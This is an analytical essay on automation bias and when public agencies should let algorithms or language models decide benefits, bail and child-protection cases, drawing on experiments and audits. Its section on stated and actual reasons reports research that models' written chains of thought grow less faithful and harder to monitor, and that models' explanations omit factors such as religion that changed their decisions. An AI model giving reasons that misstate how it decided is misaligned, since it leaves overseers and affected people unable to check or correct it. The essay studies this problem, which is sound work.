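In the classic experiment on automation bias, in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked student volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring gauges that were always right. Some volunteers also had a computer aid that usually alerted them when something needed attention. When the aid missed an event, volunteers who had it responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, volunteers followed it about two-thirds of the time.

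The volunteers' situation resembles that of a benefits official who has a claimant's payslips on one screen and a fraud flag on another, although the volunteers were not pilots and nothing bad could happen to them. The official has all the information she needs to reject the flag, if she looks at it. Michigan's staff, who started from cases the computer had flagged, still got many fraud findings wrong.

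Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested the idea on public decisions in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction about a teacher, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were as likely to follow the algorithm as the expert, both in a first group of 605 people and in a second of 904. In the second group, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, again regardless of its source. Such selective use could let a prejudiced official cite a machine's advice when it matches her views and ignore it otherwise.

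When the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, the selective pattern did not appear. They suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had just reached a crisis point, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it. The result on automation bias shows only that participants deferred no more to a machine's advice than to an expert's, and they could have deferred too much to both.

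Judges in the same courtroom can follow a tool's advice too much and also overrule it too much. The mid-Atlantic judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. Yet the share of defendants they released fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detention, even though defendants just on either side of that score posed much the same risk. An agency that counts only how often its staff disagree with a tool would miss this, because a moderate rate of disagreement may combine many bad overrides with many bad agreements.

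### Child-protection screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether to investigate a report that someone is mistreating a child. Since 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A screener who wants to dismiss a report with one of the highest scores needs a supervisor's approval.

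For a while a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool, so some of the scores it showed were too high or too low. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used this as a natural experiment. They worked out what the scores should have been and checked what the screeners had done. The screeners had changed their behaviour after getting the tool, so they were paying attention to it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even when overruling the score required a supervisor's approval.

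This is the best evidence that officials can catch a machine's errors as they happen. The screeners had heard the allegation and could open the family's records, so they had a separate source for many of the facts the tool had garbled. The study provides less evidence about errors that come from the model itself, such as giving too much weight to a parent's use of public services, which nobody can see by looking up a record.

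Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied four years of the screeners' decisions and interviewed some of the screeners. If the county had acted on the tool alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. They said they did this by considering the whole situation and allowing for what they thought the tool got wrong. Whether the smaller gap is an improvement depends on whether the additional investigations would have protected anyone. Removals from home, which the tool is designed to predict, can't settle that question because they partly reflect earlier decisions by the same agency. Still, discretion narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County, whereas it widened one in Kentucky.

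A randomized trial by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills also measured what happened to the children. In another American county, teams of workers saw a risk score for some reports and not for others. Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the team had seen the score. Teams that saw it were, if anything, less inclined to investigate children with high scores and more inclined to investigate those with low ones, so the improvement does not seem to have come from following the score. Grimon and Mills think that the score covered the family's history, which left the teams free to concentrate on the details of the allegation.

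If that is right, a tool can improve decisions without users agreeing with it more often. Compliance, which reformers in Kentucky and Virginia watched closely, would then be a poor measure of whether a tool is working. But this is only one trial, and the serious injuries it counts are rare, so a larger trial might find a smaller benefit or none.

### Worse than the better partner

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, with 370 separate results, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that humans and machines working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. They still did better on average than the human alone, by about 0.64 of a standard deviation.

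Both findings can result from an ordinary pattern of overrides. Suppose a machine is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an official working alone would be right in 700. She overrules the machine in 100 cases and is right in 40 of them. Together they get 780 cases right, which is 80 more than she would have managed alone and 20 fewer than the machine. An agency that compares her work before and after buying the tool will report a success. To beat the machine, she has to be right in more than half of the cases in which she overrules it. Her skill in the other cases doesn't affect the result, because she follows the machine in those.

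The average combines two very different results. When the human was better than the machine alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 of a standard deviation. When the machine was better, adding the human made results worse by 0.54. A person who is good at a task is presumably also better at telling when advice about it is wrong. As machines improve relative to officials, we should therefore expect letting officials overrule them to do more harm, unless the officials contribute something the machine lacks.

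Vaccaro and her co-authors found that combining people and machines led to losses mainly in tasks where people chose between options, as most public decisions require. The combination seemed to help with tasks such as writing or making images, but there were too few studies to be sure. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, and many used untrained online volunteers with little at stake. They also mostly gave the human and the machine the same information, which leaves out the main reason for having a caseworker, who can learn more by ringing the claimant.

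According to Angelova and colleagues, a study of professional radiologists found that an algorithm's predictions did not, on average, make them more likely to reach the right decision unless the radiologists also had information about the context of the case.

### Losing the skill

An official who relies on a machine for years may get worse at noticing its mistakes. The clearest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 paper, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021 but still carried out some examinations without it.

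Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months of intermittent help from AI seems to have been enough to affect even very experienced doctors.

The study was not randomized, so the fall may have other causes, such as healthier patients among those examined without AI in the second period, or busier doctors. A drop of six percentage points in three months is surprisingly fast for the loss of a well-practised skill. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's highlight and looked less carefully when it wasn't there. That would still be a problem, but probably one that is easier to fix than a lost skill.

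Skill loss matters when an institution relies on professionals to catch a tool's errors or to take over when the tool breaks down. If a benefits office lets a model choose every claim for review, it will eventually have staff who have never had to spot a suspicious claim themselves, and their agreement with the model will be little evidence that the model is right. Skill loss is not a reason to reject a tool that is always available and better than the professional. Few people mind, for example, that accountants are worse at adding up than they used to be.

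### What good overriders do differently

Angelova and colleagues found that the successful tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city were similar to the rest in demographics, politics and years of experience. The successful judges overruled the tool about as often, and for defendants who looked much the same in the data, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the successful group reliably, so the court could not have let only those judges overrule the tool.

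The difference seems to lie in how the judges used information that the tool did not. The researchers built a model that predicted each group's release decisions from the facts the tool also had. The weaker judges did worse than the model of themselves, as Goldberg's clinicians had in 1970. The stronger judges did better than theirs, so departing from their usual pattern improved their decisions. This is the positive *C* that the lens model allows for and earlier research had seldom found. It partly answers the question Grove and Meehl left open, whether a poor average conceals some successful overrides. The study found such overrides in a minority of judges, but it can't show which kinds of case deserve one.

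Every judge had most of this extra information. Hearings were held by video link from the jail and lasted under five minutes, and judges generally decided beforehand from a written report. The report included information that the score did not count, such as the defendant's address and any aggravating factors noted by the pretrial officer. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors, which predict a good deal. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic facts such as race than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail, and were much more likely to order treatment or counselling.

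Feedback may also contribute, but selective labels distort it, because bail judges learn only how the people they released behaved. After one of their defendants was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges detained many more people whom the tool rated low-risk, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The stronger judges were less likely to react to such news. Child-protection screeners get somewhat better feedback, because a family they wrongly dismiss may well come to the agency's attention again.

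Researchers have tested workload mostly in laboratories. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring an automated system missed many of its failures if they had two other tasks to do, but caught nearly all of them if they had none. An official with a queue of files also has several tasks, so a reviewer with time to read the file may do better than these studies of hurried decisions suggest. Time alone didn't help the judges in the city, though, who all worked from the same short report and mostly misread it.

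Incentives can change how often officials follow a machine's advice without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to accept recommendations to detain. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. In Virginia, incentives seem to have made judges more lenient. The state's separate score for sex offenders could only authorize longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

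Voters notice when a released defendant commits a crime but not when someone is detained needlessly, so a judge who fears voters has more reason to be harsh than accurate. Accountability worked better when Skitka and her colleagues repeated their flight experiment in 2000 and told some volunteers that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Those volunteers checked the gauges more often and made fewer mistakes.

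## What changes when the machine is a language model

The judges and screeners who improved on their tools did so mostly by using facts the tools didn't have. A large language model can read the whole file, so officials may lose some of that advantage. For example, if a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital, the model can read her discharge letter. It may therefore catch broken-leg exceptions that a formula can't record.

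The main argument for trusting the machine is also weaker for a language model. Grove and Meehl's 136 studies compared people with fixed rules, whereas a language model weighs each file afresh, which makes it in some ways more like a clinician than a formula. When it departs from the usual answer because of a discharge letter, it may have found a real exception, or it may be giving too much weight to an ordinary fact, as caseworkers often do. The older studies can't show which, so language models need their own tests, and these need to be fuller than the test of Llama 3 on the Dane County bail cases.

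### Posner and Saran's experiments

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 31 US federal judges on a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The judges had decided the appeal in an earlier experiment. It came in four versions, which differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

GPT-4o's rulings depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but this didn't work.

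Posner and Saran then ran a second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, with a newer model, GPT-5, and 61 federal judges. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case, in which a passenger is hurt in a traffic accident while a friend is driving him. The participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. Posner and Saran varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a rule, which ties the answer to a definite fact, or a standard, which calls for judgment. GPT-5 got every case right. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026.

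These are good results for the models if a judge's job is to apply the law as written. A defendant's likeability shouldn't decide a point of law, and a judge who lets it do so adds noise. Posner is less impressed, pointing out that law students also apply the law rigidly and asking whether anyone would want them as judges. His worry is fair when the strict legal answer would be unjust, but it needs evidence that judges' sympathies tend to go to the people who deserve them.

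A bigger limitation is that both experiments gave participants settled facts. A benefit appeal often depends on whether the claimant is telling the truth about who lives in her house, and nobody has to work that out in a written exercise. The second experiment also needed questions with right answers so that the researchers could score it. Where the law could support either outcome, Posner says he would rather have a human flip the coin, so that people can argue about it.

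Sentencing has no set of correct answers to check against, so *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average sentence as its benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges themselves did, and the study concludes that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

That doesn't follow. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is three years, and judges impose five on average, with a standard deviation of two. Their average squared error is 4 + 4 = 8, by the earlier formula for bias and noise. A model that always imposes six and a half years is closer to the judges' average than a typical judge is, but its squared error is 12.25. The study does suggest that a model would make a defendant's sentence depend less on which judge they get.

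### What courts and agencies are doing

Public bodies have adopted these models faster than anyone has tested them on public decisions. The Petrie-Flom Center's *The Use of AI by Government Healthcare Agencies* cites a US government audit that found uses of generative AI, the kind that writes text, increased ninefold across 11 federal agencies between 2023 and 2024. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the government's 2025 inventory lists 3,611 federal uses of AI of all kinds, 445 of which agencies classed as "high-impact". Many of these won't involve language models, and the totals don't measure how often the systems make mistakes.

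Most federal judges say in surveys that they use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago account. One appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful and disclosed it, though the court didn't end up deciding the case on that point. Lawyers use these tools too, and judges have sanctioned some of them for filing documents with citations that a model made up.

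Arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute pay a private decision-maker, may go further with AI before the courts do. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform and promises faster and much cheaper rulings. Nevada's plan to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment appeals had a similar aim. Time and cost are easy to measure, but an agency could meet both targets while getting more appeals wrong. To check for this, officials would need to decide a sample of the same appeals without seeing the drafts, and someone would then need to examine the cases where the decisions differed.

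Error rates can be hard to get even when a company may have them. Patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of America's public health insurance for older people, are suing UnitedHealth over an AI program that they say denied them necessary care. In March 2026 a federal court ordered the defendants to disclose the program's error rates. The patients estimate the error rate at 90%, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The true rate is probably lower, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

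### Variants of one case

A language model's answer may change from one run to the next, or because of a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a name or the order of the paragraphs.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both problems in 18 models. They wrote questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam, and grouped them into 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every variant six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when the researchers required four correct answers in a row on all four variants, those models passed only 86% of the families on average.

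If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from variants that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from variants it sometimes got right. An agency could catch many of the inconsistent errors by running each file several times and giving an official any file with conflicting answers, but this would not catch errors the model repeats on every run. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of reading contracts, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on 25 of 30 questions, and four of those 25 answers were wrong.

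People were no more consistent than the best models in the Google test. Four people tried the original version of each question, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136, or 63%. The five best models answered a given question correctly four times in a row 94% to 98% of the time. The comparison is rough, but the selection of questions favoured the people, since Kelly and colleagues kept questions that at least one earlier model had failed and at least three of the four people had solved.

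Most of the models' mistakes involved pictures. On text-only questions, the nine best models passed 83% to 97% of the families. A typed benefit file should therefore be safer than one full of scanned letters and handwritten notes.

A less common mistake matters more for public decisions. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered the familiar version of a question and missed the detail the researchers had changed, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with an altered condition. Exceptional claimants often differ from ordinary ones in only one detail. A model that makes this mistake treats a claimant with a discharge letter in her file like everyone else who missed an appointment.

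Less evidence exists on whether personal details that ought to be irrelevant change a model's judgments. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten moral dilemmas when researchers reworded them. Changing the demographic details of the people involved altered GPT-5.5's verdict in two of ten sets of cases, or one of ten when it reasoned before answering. Ten sets are too few for a reliable rate, but an agency should still want to know whether such details change its own model's verdicts before using it on claims from people of different nationalities.

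### Stated and actual reasons

A language model can write a clear, personal explanation of a refusal, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. It may therefore only appear to answer one of the strongest objections to risk scores.

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning. The steps such a model does write down may have played little part in its answer. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to solve problems without visible reasoning improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text.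 Written reasoning will therefore probably become a weaker guide to how models reach their answers as they improve. Both teams are mainly worried about AI agents doing harm unnoticed, but an official who relies on a model's draft reasons has the same problem.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. The researchers gave a model two copies of an application that differed in one respect and checked whether the decision changed. In one test with 2,500 loan applications, they varied a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but religion was cited as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair with identical finances, one response described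 the applicant's debts as an insurmountable concern, while the other described them as outweighed by his good credit.

The effects were small, mostly between three and five percentage points, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. But a rejected applicant who received that letter about his debts could not know that religion had mattered. He might spend a year paying off loans that weren't the deciding reason for his rejection.

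Officials' reasons can mislead too. Sympathy influenced the judges in the war crimes experiment, and judges rarely mention such feelings in their opinions. Posner calls the gap between how courts justify decisions and how they make them the "paradox of the official story", and notes that models learn from the justifications. One advantage of a model is that an agency can change the nationality on a thousand old files, rerun them and count how many decisions change, which it could never do with a judge.

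A written reason is still useful when it commits the agency to a fact. If a refusal letter says that a woman earned $1,000 in March, she can dispute that figure with her payslip, even if something else led the model to refuse her. The letter is much less useful as evidence that the agency treated her as it treats everyone else.

### One model in many agencies

Officials tend to make different mistakes, so a person wrongly refused at one office may be approved at another or on appeal. If every office uses the same model, she may get the same wrong answer everywhere.

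This concern predates language models. Campaigners complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator, that faulty eligibility software from Deloitte had wrongly ended many people's public health insurance in Texas. Twenty other states used the same software, so if the campaigners are right, one supplier's error may have reached 21 states. The regulator has not acted on the complaint, and the fault remains an allegation.

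Using a second model to check the first would help less than one might expect. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 valid claims, and a second model that would also wrongly refuse 50 of the 1,000 reviews those refusals. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the second will uphold only two or three of the wrongful refusals. If they share 60% of their mistakes, it will uphold 30.

Models from different companies seem to share mistakes. In question families where at least three models failed, Kelly and colleagues found that the hardest variant accounted for an average of 61% of the failures, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random variant. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three. Arcuschin and colleagues also found shared biases. In the hiring test, models from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic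 and the Chinese developer Qwen favoured applicants whose names suggested they were Black, by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points, and mostly didn't mention it.

A shared mistake is easier to find because it appears in thousands of files, and one correction can fix it everywhere. But someone has to compare the files to find it. Robodebt also made the same mistake in every case, and it ran for more than four years.

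Suppliers also replace their models, often within months. Two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable passed 50% and 74% of the question families in the Google test. Despite the improvement, an agency that had measured its error rate with the first version would not know its error rate with the second, or which claimants the new mistakes affected. A written formula, by contrast, stays the same until someone amends it. Caputo, a professor at Johns Hopkins, argues that a large enough change to a model can amount to amending the rule the agency applies, and should require new legal process. He also proposes that agencies keep a file on each system, recording its purpose, test results and versions. Deciding which changes are large enough will be difficult, since the agency has to test the new version to find out.

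### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about how much authority people should give to systems far more capable than today's. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that some employees at Anthropic, which makes Claude, think humanity will hand authority to such systems, and in many cases should, once it can do so safely. People who hold this view compare it to self-driving cars, saying that people should mostly stop driving if the statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Grove and Meehl made much the same argument about formulas.

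Mills also collected remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. But he had also said people should stay in charge in what would be many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

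Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". His colleague Dean Ball said the view Mills described was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk expects people to end up "like pet Labradors", but has also backed technology to link human brains to computers so that people can keep up.

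Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. In his view, the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, reported that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had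 not addressed his earlier remarks.

Castro seems right to suggest that the two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say they oppose letting AI govern, but their companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision. The line between governing and completing a task is hard to draw in a welfare office. A machine that decided a benefit appeal from beginning to end would be completing a task, but it would also be using the state's power over the person who appealed.

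## Conditions for letting the machine's answer stand

An agency that lets a machine decide benefit appeals from beginning to end has to find out whether it decides them well. The studies and failures described so far support eight conditions for letting a machine's answer stand. The conditions should be stricter the more force the answer has and the harder a mistake is to undo. A score that only triggers a reminder letter can fail several of them, but a result that no official may change should meet them all.

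### Lawful authority

The agency needs legal power to let a machine decide, and the machine must also apply the law correctly. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), an Australian consultation paper, counts 46 instances of primary legislation that authorize automated decisions. One is a social security provision from 2001 that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. Robodebt was still unlawful, because the power to use a computer did not allow the department to average people's incomes.

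If the law requires a less accurate method than the best one available, the agency should ask Parliament to change the law. That takes time, but Robodebt shows what can happen when a government skips this step.

Legal authority is also not enough, because a parliament can make a computer's decisions lawful without anyone knowing whether the computer makes them well. For example, an Australian bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

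### A target that matches the decision

The machine should predict what the decision depends on. One way to check is to look for cases where a correct prediction would still lead to the wrong decision. ImpactPro could correctly predict low costs for a very ill woman who had trouble getting treatment, and Virginia's sentencing score could correctly rate a young man as likely to reoffend even though his youth was a reason for leniency.

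If there are only a few such people, officials can treat them as exceptions. If there are many, or most belong to one group, the agency should choose a different target or use the score for only part of the decision.

Wang and colleagues think mismatches are common enough to justify a presumption against predictive systems. Defenders of formulas can answer that officials rely on the same flawed records, since a judge also learns about crime mainly through arrests. This is a good answer when the official has no better source of information, but some officials do have one, such as a nurse who can examine the patient.

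### A test against the officials it would replace

The test should use the agency's own staff and the kind of cases they handle. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their bail tool, but the judge in Dane County imposed less needless cash bail than the PSA would have. Neither court could have learned how its own judges compared with the tool from the other's results. If the agency might instead use the machine to advise officials, it should also test how well officials decide when they see the machine's answers.

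To compare the results, the agency can add up the harm from both kinds of error:

harm = (false positives × *L*) + false negatives

*L* is the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. Suppose that in every 1,000 claims the machine makes 80 false positives and 40 false negatives, while officials make 50 and 60. Officials do less harm when 50*L* + 60 is less than 80*L* + 40, which is when *L* is more than about 0.67.

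| *L* | Harm from the machine | Harm from officials | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 65 | Machine |
| 0.5 | 80 | 85 | Machine |
| 0.67 | 93 | 93 | Equal |
| 1 | 120 | 110 | Officials |
| 3 | 280 | 210 | Officials |

If a false positive means a short phone call to someone whose claim is correct, *L* may be as low as 0.1, and the agency should use the machine. If a false positive cuts off an eligible family's income, most people would put *L* above 1, and officials should keep making the decisions.

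But the agency should try other thresholds before rejecting the machine. If a higher threshold changed the machine's errors to 45 false positives and 55 false negatives, the machine would make fewer of each than the officials and be the better choice whatever the value of *L*.

Small tests can also mislead. If the agency tests the machine on 1,000 claims and officials on another 1,000, chance alone could shift the gap of 20 false negatives by about 20 in either direction. Even if the gap in false positives were exactly 30, the break-even value of *L* could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.3. With 10,000 claims each, the range would narrow to about 0.5 to 0.9.

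Someone also has to find the false negatives. A benefits agency can do this by investigating a random sample of the claims that the machine and the officials would have let through. A court can't find its false positives in the same way because of selective labels.

The test is useful even to people who think that accuracy isn't all that matters and that the state owes a claimant a human decision, because it shows how many more mistakes humans would make than the machine.

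### Publicly set costs for each error

Choosing *L* is a value judgment, so a legislature or another body with a public mandate should choose it and publish the figure before the test results come in. Otherwise an agency that has already bought the machine in the example could choose any value below 0.67 and declare the purchase a success.

The relative weight given to different errors can decide the result. In Dane County, the evidence favoured the judge only if needless cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime.

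Any threshold for acting implies a number for how bad a night in jail is, even if nobody states it, and though many people will say that no one can give such a number. By the formula given earlier, a department that acts whenever the risk is above 20% treats a false positive as a quarter as bad as a false negative.

The public body doesn't need an exact value for *L*. If everyone agrees that *L* is between 2 and 10, the officials in the example do better than the machine wherever in that range it falls. A more serious difficulty is that the same mistake hurts some people much more than others. For example, a missed payment is worse for someone with no savings. The public body could use separate values of *L* for different kinds of case.

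### Known performance for affected groups

An agency should count the machine's false positives and false negatives on live cases, separately for each affected group. Amsterdam's retrained model seemed to treat nationalities alike until the city tried it on live applications.

This condition requires the agency to know how error rates differ between groups and to justify those differences in public. It doesn't require equal error rates, which can conflict with other kinds of fairness, as the dispute over COMPAS showed.

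Privacy advocates reasonably object that testing for bias by nationality means recording people's nationality. Testing a sample and keeping those records from the staff who make decisions would reduce the intrusion.

Even a careful test may reveal little about how accurate the machine is for a small group. If the machine wrongly flags 5 of 100 people in a group, its true rate of wrong flags for that group could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. An agency in this position should admit that it doesn't know whether the machine treats the group fairly.

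### A way to detect drift

A machine can become less accurate after it has done well in a test, even if nobody changes it. If a new form helped claimants avoid mistakes, for example, the base rate of mistakes would fall and a larger share of the machine's flags would be wrong. To notice, the agency needs to keep checking new cases by finding the correct answers without relying on the machine.

An agency may also move the machine to a different job. The US Department of Homeland Security's latest AI policy tells its offices to share their models with one another. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warned that a model reviewed for one mission could end up in another where the original privacy and civil rights analysis doesn't apply, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

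Defenders of formulas could fairly complain that officials' judgment also drifts and that agencies seldom check it. The agency can test both the formula and the officials on the same new cases.

### Errors that officials can find and undo in time

A review in Australia's aged care system can take up to 90 days, and the reviewer can't set a new level of funding. The reviewer can only reassess the person and put the new answers into the same tool, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026), a policy paper by an independent MP. This corrects an assessor's mistake, but if the formula is wrong about someone with an unusual illness, running it again will give the same wrong result.

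How quickly an agency must correct errors depends on what happens to people while they wait. A family with no money for food can't wait as long as someone expecting a small tax refund. Some harm is permanent. A court can release a man it wrongly jailed, but it can't give him back the days or the job he lost. For decisions like this, the court has to catch most errors beforehand rather than rely on a right of appeal alone.

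Huq would object that appeals can create as many mistakes as they correct. The agency should therefore check whether its reviewers' changes are right.

### A named body that answers for the errors

An identifiable body must have the power to suspend the machine and a duty to act when the same error keeps appearing. The tribunal that kept finding the error in Robodebt had no power to suspend it.

Australia's legislative drafters already follow part of this principle. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a law that allows automated decisions must specify who may arrange for them, and this will "inevitably be someone senior", such as the minister. But a minister who promised savings from a system has a reason not to look for its mistakes, so the system also needs an independent auditor.

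Susienka could reply that being accountable for a system does not make a minister accountable to the man imprisoned because of its output. A decision that grave requires both a body accountable for the tool and a judge who takes responsibility for the sentence.

### Who has to prove what

Wang and colleagues argue that the developers of a predictive system should always have to justify it. Diane Hoffmann, a law professor at the University of Maryland, argues in her Petrie-Flom Center essay that US federal impact assessments instead assume an agency will use AI and consider only how to reduce the risks. She thinks agencies should first decide whether to use AI for a decision at all, after considering the interests at stake, the kind of decision, the technology, the role of human judgment and the law.

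The machine's supporters should bear the burden of proof when the machine has not been tested locally, when mistakes are hard to undo, or when the machine would do something officials had not been doing, such as raising debts against hundreds of thousands of people. A new machine can repeat a mistake in every file before anyone notices, whereas officials' mistakes usually vary.

Once a fair test shows that the machine does less harm at the published value of *L*, and it meets the other conditions, the burden of proof should move to those who want to keep the status quo, because delay then harms people too. In the example, if *L* is 0.5, the machine does less harm by the equivalent of five false negatives per 1,000 claims. For an office that handles 100,000 claims a year, a year's delay would do harm equivalent to 500 false negatives. Anyone who still wants officials to decide should explain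 what claimants would get in return. If the supplier replaces the model or the law changes, the burden returns to the machine's supporters.

Often nobody has properly tested either the machine or the officials. In that case, the agency should trust neither by default and should try both on a limited number of cases where it can reverse mistakes.

### Three systems against the list

| Condition | Robodebt | Bail scores | Aged care tool |
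|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful authority | No | Usually | Yes |
| Matching target | No: yearly averages for fortnightly pay | Partly: arrests for crimes | Unknown |
| Test against officials | None known | Results differ by place | None known |
| Public costs of errors | None known | Only implied by thresholds | None known |
| Performance for groups | Worst for people with uneven pay | Known for race in some places | Unknown |
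| Way to detect drift | Department ignored the warnings | Local validation, where courts do it | Independent review due in 2027 |
| Errors undone in time | No | Not for days in jail | No |
| Body that answers | Not while the scheme ran | Judge for the decision, often nobody for the tool | Department, but no standing auditor |

Robodebt fails the first two conditions, and meeting the later ones could not have made it acceptable, because a department can't justify unlawful debts by saving money elsewhere.

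Bail scores need to be judged separately in each place. A court with a good local test, like the one in the mid-Atlantic city, could reasonably treat a recommendation to release as the default. Dane County had no such grounds. Even a good score should not bind a judge to detain someone, because it predicts arrests and the court can't give back time spent in jail.

The aged care tool has legal authority but very little evidence to support it. That is a reason to let people correct its results until someone has tested them, though it doesn't show that assessors would do better. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) criticises the government's late fix for covering only "clearly incorrect" cases. That limit would make sense if the tool were known to be right in ordinary cases, but nobody knows that yet.

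### Canada's Directive

Canada has the broadest official test of the three countries considered here. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgment, including simple rules. It would therefore have covered a scheme like Robodebt. The directive also applies when an officer makes the final decision, according to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

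Before launch, a department must rate the system's likely impact from level I, for brief and reversible effects, to level IV, for irreversible ones. According to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, adopting the required safeguards doesn't lower the level. The department must also consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the data and model for bias, and monitor the results. An assistant deputy minister is normally responsible, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

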